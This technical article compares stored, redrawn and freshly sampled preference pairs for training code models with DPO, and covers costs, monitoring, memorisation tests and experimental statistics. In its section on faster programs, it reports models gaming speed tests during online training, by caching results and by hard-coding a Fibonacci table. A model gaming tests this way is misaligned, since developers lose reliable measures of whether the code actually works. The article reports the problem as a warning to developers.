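Online DPO generates its pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that uses a reward model to score the answers. For code, unit tests can do this instead:

1. Sample several programs per problem from the current model.
2. Run the tests.
3. Pair a working program with a failing one.
4. Update the model with the DPO loss.
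5. Return to the first step with the updated model.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this loop to LiveCodeBench problems, comparing only two programs at a time and preferring the one that passes more tests. After three rounds of DPO, the model solved 57.6% of easy held-out problems, 14.5% of medium ones and 8.7% of hard ones. At a success rate of 8.7%, at most 16% of random pairs contain one working and one failing program. Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass makes more pairs usable, but the preferred program may also fail some tests.

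Developers can also generate new programs less often. The iterative version described in *MaPPO* (2025) divides the prompts into subsets. For each subset in turn, it freezes the current model, samples answers, and trains on them. New samples don't guarantee better results, since iterative DPO scored below SFT on APPS in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### How a pool goes stale

A stored program's test result stays the same, but the model may stop writing programs like it. Suppose that 86 of a problem's 100 stored programs fail, 50 because unnecessary code after the function makes them crash and 36 because of a faulty loop. During training, the model soon learns to stop after the function. 100 new samples then contain 53 working programs, two that crash and 45 with a faulty loop.

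Redrawing from the old pool would still put a crashing program in 58% of pairs, although crashes now make up only 4% of the model's failures. These pairs produce smaller updates as their margins grow, so more than half of the training examples would contribute little to training. Something similar probably happened in Gee and colleagues' runs, where the pretrained models often added unnecessary code and CodeLlama-13B's answers became much shorter after DPO.

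A pool built once also leaves out the problems it missed for the whole run, even if the model gets better at solving them. A problem needs at least two working programs among 100 samples to enter the pool, so one that the starting model solves once in 200 tries has only a 9% chance of getting in. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 3%, a new set of 100 samples has an 80% chance of including two working programs, so sampling again later could add the problem.

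### Fixed working programs and fresh failing ones

A developer could keep the stored working programs and refresh only the failing ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* analyses a similar case, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

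Training amounts to SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples because the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The pushes against the rejected answers therefore cancel out, leaving the push towards the chosen ones. Small differences in the pairs' weights produce the penalty.

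An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supported this prediction. The table shows averages over three runs on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO with fresh rejected answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

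DPO did slightly better on all five benchmarks, but SFT alone achieved most of the same gain over the starting model. The benchmarks cover chat, general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and maths, but not code.

The theorem does not carry over directly to code because it uses every sample as a rejected answer, whether good or bad. With tests, a developer would reject only failing programs. The pushes then no longer cancel out. If $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the model's total chance of writing a failing program, the average over failing samples is

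$$\sum_{y\,\text{fails}} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta P_{\text{fail}}}{P_{\text{fail}}} = \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{fail}}$$

While margins are small, training on newly sampled failing programs thus helps lower the model's total chance of failure. On average, this effect extends to failing programs that no one has sampled, which a fixed pool cannot achieve once the model has changed. The calculation assumes sampling at temperature 1, and no experiment appears to have tested its prediction on code.

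A small share of new answers may be enough. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. When the chosen answers were good, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% gave 39.2. When the chosen answers were poor, replacing 10% raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. For code, then, new failing programs would probably not make up for working programs of poor quality.

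### Exploration and faster programs

If the goal is faster code, the stored working programs can themselves become a limit. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, studied this at Alibaba's Qwen team with a 7-billion-parameter code model. They compared SFT and DPO on stored samples with GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement learning methods that generate new programs throughout training. EvalPerf and Mercury are benchmarks that measure both correctness and speed, and higher speed scores are better:

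| Training | EvalPerf pass@1 | EvalPerf speed | Mercury pass@1 | Mercury speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 77.6 | 77.2% | 74.8 |
| SFT on the fastest working programs | 79.2% | 77.9 | 83.2% | 66.4 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 81.9% | 87.6 | 85.5% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 84.0 | 87.5% | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 82.0 | 89.9% | 76.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 84.3% | 88.8 | 90.8% | 79.0 |

Training on stored data gave faster programs on EvalPerf, while training on new samples gave faster ones on Mercury, which has harder problems. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the starting model solves a hard problem, it often does so by slow brute force. Even the fastest stored program may then be slow, and choosing a different one each epoch would not help.

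This is limited evidence for online DPO, because GRPO and RLOO differ from DPO in their losses as well as their data. DPO's speed score on Mercury also varied between runs, and another DPO run in the paper's final comparison scored 76.7, above both the untrained model and RLOO. The gap in the table may therefore come partly from the settings rather than from a firm limit on what a model can learn from stored data.

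Feng and colleagues got the best overall results by using both methods. They first ran DPO on stored pairs, 90% of them chosen for correctness and 10% for speed, and then used RLOO to make the programs faster. A developer could likewise start by redrawing from a pool and generate new samples only once progress slows.

Generating new programs also lets the model find and exploit weaknesses in the tests. In Feng and colleagues' runs, one program cached its earlier results, so it looked fast in repeated timings. Another replaced the calculation of Fibonacci numbers with a table that ended at the 30th. Such programs can also get into a stored pool, but a developer can check the pool before training. With online training, the model can learn a trick in one epoch and use it more in the next.

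### What new samples cost

For example, a run with 200 problems and 30 epochs that uses one pair per problem in each epoch trains on 6,000 pairs. If one unit is the compute for a forward pass over one program, and sampling a program is assumed to take one unit too, training on a pair takes about eight units. Each of the two programs takes three units in the trained model, because the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and one unit in the reference model. Training on all 6,000 pairs therefore takes about 48,000 units, however the developer obtains them.

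The last two columns show the total time on one processor if testing a program takes a tenth of a second or a minute:

| Source of programs | Programs sampled | Total compute, in units | Testing at 0.1 s each | Testing at 60 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 100 per problem | 20,000 | 68,000 | 33 minutes | 333 hours |
| The same pool, plus 2 new samples per problem each epoch | 32,000 | 80,000 | 53 minutes | 533 hours |
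| A new pool of 100 every 10 epochs | 60,000 | 108,000 | 1.7 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 new samples per problem each epoch | 60,000 | 108,000 | 1.7 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 100 new samples per problem each epoch | 600,000 | 648,000 | 17 hours | 10,000 hours |

Sampling 100 new programs every epoch takes about 9.5 times as much compute as using one pool, and training uses at most 2% of those programs. The difference in running time is probably larger, because models write programs one token at a time but can process a finished program all at once. Speed pairs take even more compute because the programs must be timed. At 250 runs per program and a tenth of a second per run, timing takes 139 hours of processor time for one pool and about 4,170 hours for new samples every epoch.

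Drawing 10 samples per problem every epoch takes as much sampling as drawing a pool of 100 every 10 epochs, but the small batches are better for problems of medium difficulty and the large pools for hard ones. If the model solves a problem 14% of the time, 10 samples have a 78% chance of including both a working and a failing program. At a success rate of 2%, that chance falls to 18%, while a pool of 100 still has an 87% chance of containing a working program.

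The second row of the table covers refreshing only the failing programs. At a success rate of 14%, two samples include at least one failing program 98% of the time, so the developer can nearly always replace the rejected program. This takes only 18% more compute than using the pool alone.

### When to use each option

Random redrawing from a single pool works well when training runs are short, tests are reliable and problems have many working solutions. It also suits code that is slow to test. *RAPO-Sol* (2026), a method for training models to write Solidity smart contracts, uses stored pairs partly because online training would require rebuilding every sample as an executable project.

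A selection rule is more useful when many labels are wrong or when the two programs in a speed pair take nearly the same time to run. Simple filters, such as better tests or a minimum difference in running time, are a sensible first step because they need no extra network. A learned scheduler needs thousands of pairs to train on and should at least beat a random choice of the same number of pairs.

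New samples are worth generating when the model's mistakes have changed a lot, when many problems had too few working programs at the start, or when the stored programs are too slow to learn from. They also require quick tests that are hard to exploit. If those conditions hold, a good first step is to refresh the failing programs or rebuild the pool once or twice, which takes less compute than sampling a full new pool every epoch.

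## Monitoring a run and testing whether redrawing helped

Training loss is a poor guide to whether redrawing is working, because new examples keep it higher than repeated ones would. Six other measurements are more useful. A developer should take each of them once before training, as a baseline, and then after every epoch or every few epochs:

| Measure | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
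| Held-out loss | Average loss on the same held-out pairs (or solutions, for SFT) every time | Rises while pass@1 falls |
| Chosen gain | Log-probability of the working solutions, minus the reference model's | Negative and still falling |
| Margin | β times the chosen gain minus the rejected gain | Grows on training pairs but not on held-out ones |
| pass@1 and pass@100 | Sample programs for unseen problems and run the tests | Either one falls |
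| Distinct working programs | Expected number of different programs among ten working ones | Drops below the starting model's value |
| Overlap with the pool | Share of outputs that match a program used in training, minus the starting model's share | Keeps rising after pass@1 has levelled off |

A chosen gain of −6 on a 60-token program means that each token has become only about 10% less probable on average.

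A developer can measure pass@1 on any problem with tests, so all 90 MBPP validation problems are usable, including the 50 that StarCoder-1B's filter removed. Drawing ten samples per problem after each of 30 epochs produces 27,000 programs, fewer than the 38,400 in the original pool. Pass@100 needs ten times as many samples, so it makes sense to measure it at only a few checkpoints.

Counting distinct programs is misleading if one model has more working samples than another. If $c$ working programs include $n_j$ copies of program $j$, the expected number of different programs among $m$ of them is

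$$\sum_j \left(1 - \binom{c-n_j}{m}\Big/\binom{c}{m}\right)$$

If one model has 60 working samples, made up of 12 programs with five copies each, and another has 20, made up of ten programs with two copies each, the second is slightly more varied at equal sample size. Ten working samples drawn at random contain 7.6 different programs on average from the second model and 7.3 from the first, even though the first has more programs in total.

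### Why held-out loss can mislead

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its competitive programming system, reports that the validation loss of a 1-billion-parameter model began to rise after about 50,000 training steps, while its training loss kept falling. The share of problems the model solved, with ten submissions selected from 1,024 samples, continued to rise well past that point.

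AlphaCode's developers suggested that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones. Suppose a validation problem has two stored solutions, to which the model gives probabilities of 2% and 0.2%. Their average loss is 5.06. If training changes the probabilities to 10% and 0.01%, the average loss rises to 5.76, although the chance of writing one of the two rises from 2.2% to 10%. The loss rises because the unusual solution becomes 20 times less likely, which reduces the variety of the model's solutions but not their correctness.

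*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of harder Python tasks. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 37.7% to 39.5% for one model and from 40.8% to 42.5% for the other between the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and a later one. Each gain is only four tasks out of 228, so these results are only weak support for AlphaCode's.

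DPO's held-out loss can also rise because the model becomes more confident. If the model ranks 90% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin is 1 or −1, the average loss is 0.41. If the margins grow to 5 and −5 with the same pairs ranked correctly, the loss rises to 0.51. Recording the share of pairs with a positive margin alongside the loss makes this easy to recognise.

Held-out loss is still a useful warning and takes little compute to measure. When it starts to rise, the developer should keep the checkpoint and measure pass@1 before deciding whether to stop. The final score should come from a separate set of problems, because the best of 30 noisy pass@1 values is partly due to luck.

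### Chosen reward as a guide to checkpoints

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared these signals across 16 DPO configurations. The model, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, handled simulated customer-service tasks by calling software tools. Tang trained it on 161 pairs of its own successful and unsuccessful actions, varying β, the learning rate and the number of updates. The paper gives figures for three configurations:

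| Updates | Learning rate | β | Chosen reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Better in three of four domains |
| 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

The chosen reward is listed as the chosen gain in the table of measures. By Tang's definition, a value of −1.16 means the correct action is about a third as likely as it was under the reference model. Many training libraries multiply the gain by β, so values from different programs may need rescaling. Picking the checkpoint with the largest margin or the highest ranking accuracy would have selected the worst of the three. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the most useful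 sign of a healthy run.

The first two rows differ only in training length. At eight pairs per update, the better model had gone through the fixed pairs about five times and the worse one more than seven. Repetition may therefore have caused the decline, but the longer run also made more updates, and Tang did not try redrawing.

The evidence for a strict cut-off at zero gain is weak. Tang used one model without repeated runs and drew the pairs from the same tasks as the evaluation. Each chosen answer was also a single action, whereas Yin and colleagues found that whole programs can lose probability while pass@5 rises. For code, a fall in pass@1 is a better reason to stop training than a negative gain, which is a reason to run the tests.

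### Testing for memorised solutions

The most direct test is to have the model continue a training snippet, as Catal and colleagues did. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, did this with StarCoder2 models fine-tuned on 20,000 Java files for three epochs. They supplied 100 tokens and counted a snippet as memorised if the next 50 matched exactly. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model depended heavily on how many copies of a snippet the training data contained:

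| Copies in the data | Times seen in three epochs | Exact matches | Increase from before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.9% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 6 | 23.7% | 17.2 points |
| 3 | 9 | 45.1% | 32.9 points |
| More than 3 | 12 or more | 63.1% | 36.8 points |

For the most duplicated snippets, the memorisation rate was 26.3% before fine-tuning, then 45.9%, 59.5% and 63.1% after the first, second and third epochs. Validation loss did not rise during fine-tuning, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the memorisation.

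These figures suggest that training on a solution twice instead of 30 times could greatly reduce memorisation, but the rates will not transfer. The learning rate was 60 times the one Gee and colleagues used. Snippets with many copies also differ in content from unique ones. Among snippets with three copies, the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced 65% of licence notices but 25% of program logic.

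Testing short functions for memorisation requires shorter excerpts. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) used prompts of 12 to 20 tokens and compared the model's next 20 tokens with the training text. They fine-tuned models on ordinary text for up to eight epochs and found that memorisation often rose sharply before validation loss or task performance reached its best value. A partial score, based on shared sequences of four to six tokens, rose before exact copying did. Stopping when this score averaged 20 out of 100 reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Code repeats standard phrases much more than prose does, so a developer would have to set a new threshold relative to the starting model's score.

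A model can guess some targets without having memorized them, so *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* excluded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that closely resembled the prompt. It counted a match only if a control model that had not trained on the example failed to produce one. Up to a tenth of the characters in a match could differ from the target.

Redrawing allows an even closer control. Before training, the developer can randomly set aside two of a problem's 14 working solutions and never draw them. If the trained model completes 40% of the drawn solutions and 10% of the reserved ones, the 30-point difference comes from training on those particular texts. The starting model wrote both groups, so its existing tendencies affect both equally. The developer has to remove duplicates before setting solutions aside, or a reserved program might also be among the drawn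 ones.

Text matching misses programs that reproduce a training example's logic in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, had a coding agent run each original function and the model's version on ten inputs. They counted the logic as memorised if the outputs matched at least 80% of the time, the text differed substantially and a reference model did not reproduce the behaviour. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met these criteria, depending on the model and dataset. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions identified by running the code.

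That method has limited use for a pool of tested solutions, since all correct answers to a problem should behave alike, but it could detect memorised mistakes. If the pool contains the program that removes the first two occurrences of a character instead of the first and last, the developer can check whether training made that bug more common.

### Testing with altered problems

A model may also memorise which answer belongs to which description. To test for this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in a reference solution and rewrite the task description to match. For the duplicate-element problem, the new task might be to check whether any element appears at least three times. A model that still compares the array's length with that of its set has responded to the familiar wording and missed the change.

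Their index multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{HMI} = \text{similarity} \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on altered tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}}\right)$$

Similarity measures how closely the model's answers to the altered tasks match the original solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If similarity is 0.3 and accuracy falls from 40% to 24%, a relative drop of 0.4, the index is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Rewording tasks without changing their meaning had little effect on accuracy, so GPT-5's writing style is unlikely to have caused the drop.

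For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the index kept rising during SFT along with accuracy:

| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Accuracy on original tasks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.325 | 36.0% | 0.154 |
| Lowest loss | 0.292 | 40.8% | 0.186 |
| Late | 0.318 | 42.5% | 0.222 |

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on tasks outside the training data, so the increase shows greater reliance on familiar patterns, not recall of particular training answers. A developer could test for recall by altering both training problems and unseen ones and comparing the two drops in accuracy. Similarity should then be measured against the closest program in the pool, because a model trained on redrawn solutions could repeat any of several.

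Redrawing may do less well on this test than on the continuation test, because the problem descriptions still repeat every epoch.

### A four-arm experiment

The published comparison of fixed and redrawn examples did not repeat its training runs or include a larger fixed dataset. A better experiment would have four arms, each with 183 problems, 30 epochs and 5,490 training pairs:

| Arm | Training pairs | Different pairs for a problem with 14 working and 86 failing solutions |
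|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One random pair per problem, repeated every epoch | 1 |
| Redrawn | A new random pair per problem from the pool each epoch | about 29.6 |
| Stored | The redrawn arm's 5,490 pairs, shuffled into a single list | about 29.6 |
| Fresh | A new pair per problem each epoch, from programs the current model has just written | up to 30 |

All arms need the same starting model, batch size and number of updates. New pairs produce larger DPO updates than repeated ones, so the researchers should try the same few learning rates in every arm and choose the best for each arm on validation problems. They should report results for both the final checkpoint and the selected one. If a problem in the fresh arm has no new working or failing program, the researchers can take one from the pool, so that all arms train on the same problems for the same number of updates.

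Three comparisons with the redrawn arm cover the possible orderings:

| Compared with | Redrawn scores higher | No clear difference | Redrawn scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | More pairs with less repetition help | Thirty repeats do no harm in this setting | The extra pairs are worse, perhaps because of wrong labels, or repetition helps |
| Stored | Seeing every problem once per epoch helps | Redrawing is simply an easy way to use a larger dataset | Even spacing of problems hurts, which would be surprising enough to repeat the experiment |
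| Fresh | New samples bring problems, such as tricks that exploit the tests | The pool stays useful for 30 epochs | The pool goes stale |

For example, if the fixed arm did worst and the other three tied, developers could store a varied dataset once and skip both redrawing and new sampling. If only the fresh arm did better, variety within an old pool would not be enough to improve results.

If redrawing scores higher, the cause could be less repetition or more examples, and the fixed arm's scores during training help show which. If the fixed arm's pass@1 peaks at epoch 8 and then falls while copying increases, repetition is probably harming the model. If its pass@1 rises steadily but levels off below the redrawn arm's, the model more likely lacked examples. An extra arm with five stored pairs per problem, each used six times, would show whether a little variety is enough.

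### How large a difference has to be

Both models in a comparison should answer the same problems. For each problem, the researcher subtracts the fixed model's success rate from the redrawn model's, then averages the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points across HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{164}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

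and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points either way. The 15 points are an assumption that a pilot run can replace. The result fits the range in Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which gives a standard error of 1 to 2 points for HumanEval when researchers pair the problems and average over many samples. Without either step, the standard error is about 6 points, and a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant.

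Most of the 1.2-point standard error comes from the choice of problems. For a model with a 14% success rate, unlimited samples per problem would lower it only to 1.1. Using one sample per problem instead of 100 would raise it to about 4.

Training seeds add further variation. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), which taught code models to use private libraries, repeated data generation and fine-tuning four times for each of three models and found standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve small language models, code scores varied by 1.7 to 6.9 points over three seeds. With a seed standard deviation of $s$ and $R$ runs per arm, the standard error for $N$ problems is approximately

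$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{N} + \frac{2s^2}{R}}$$

For HumanEval, this gives:

| Seed standard deviation | 1 run per arm | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 points | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 points | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6.9 points | 9.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A real effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. With five runs per arm and a seed standard deviation of 1.5, that is 4.2 points. DPO's total gain for StarCoder-1B on HumanEval was at most 2.3 points, so HumanEval alone could not show whether redrawing helped. On MBPP's 500 test problems, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 3.3 points, and DPO's total gain was about 5.

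Detecting a 2-point effect with both benchmarks combined would take about 26 runs per arm. About nine would be enough to test only whether redrawing helps on these 664 problems, because the first term under the square root would then disappear. Evaluation would take much of the effort. Even with five runs per arm, sampling 100 programs per problem would produce 1.3 million programs, while the 20 training runs would use only about 110,000 pairs.

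Differences in pass@100 need a separate check because each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. If two models disagree on 16 HumanEval problems and the one trained with redrawing solves 11 of them, its pass@100 is 3.7 points higher. But a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 21% of the time.

With three comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to about 14%. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison in advance, most naturally redrawn against fixed pairs on pass@1. They should also decide how small a gap counts as a tie. With five runs per arm and both benchmarks, the confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either way, so the true effect could still be 2 points even if the observed difference between the redrawn and stored arms is zero.
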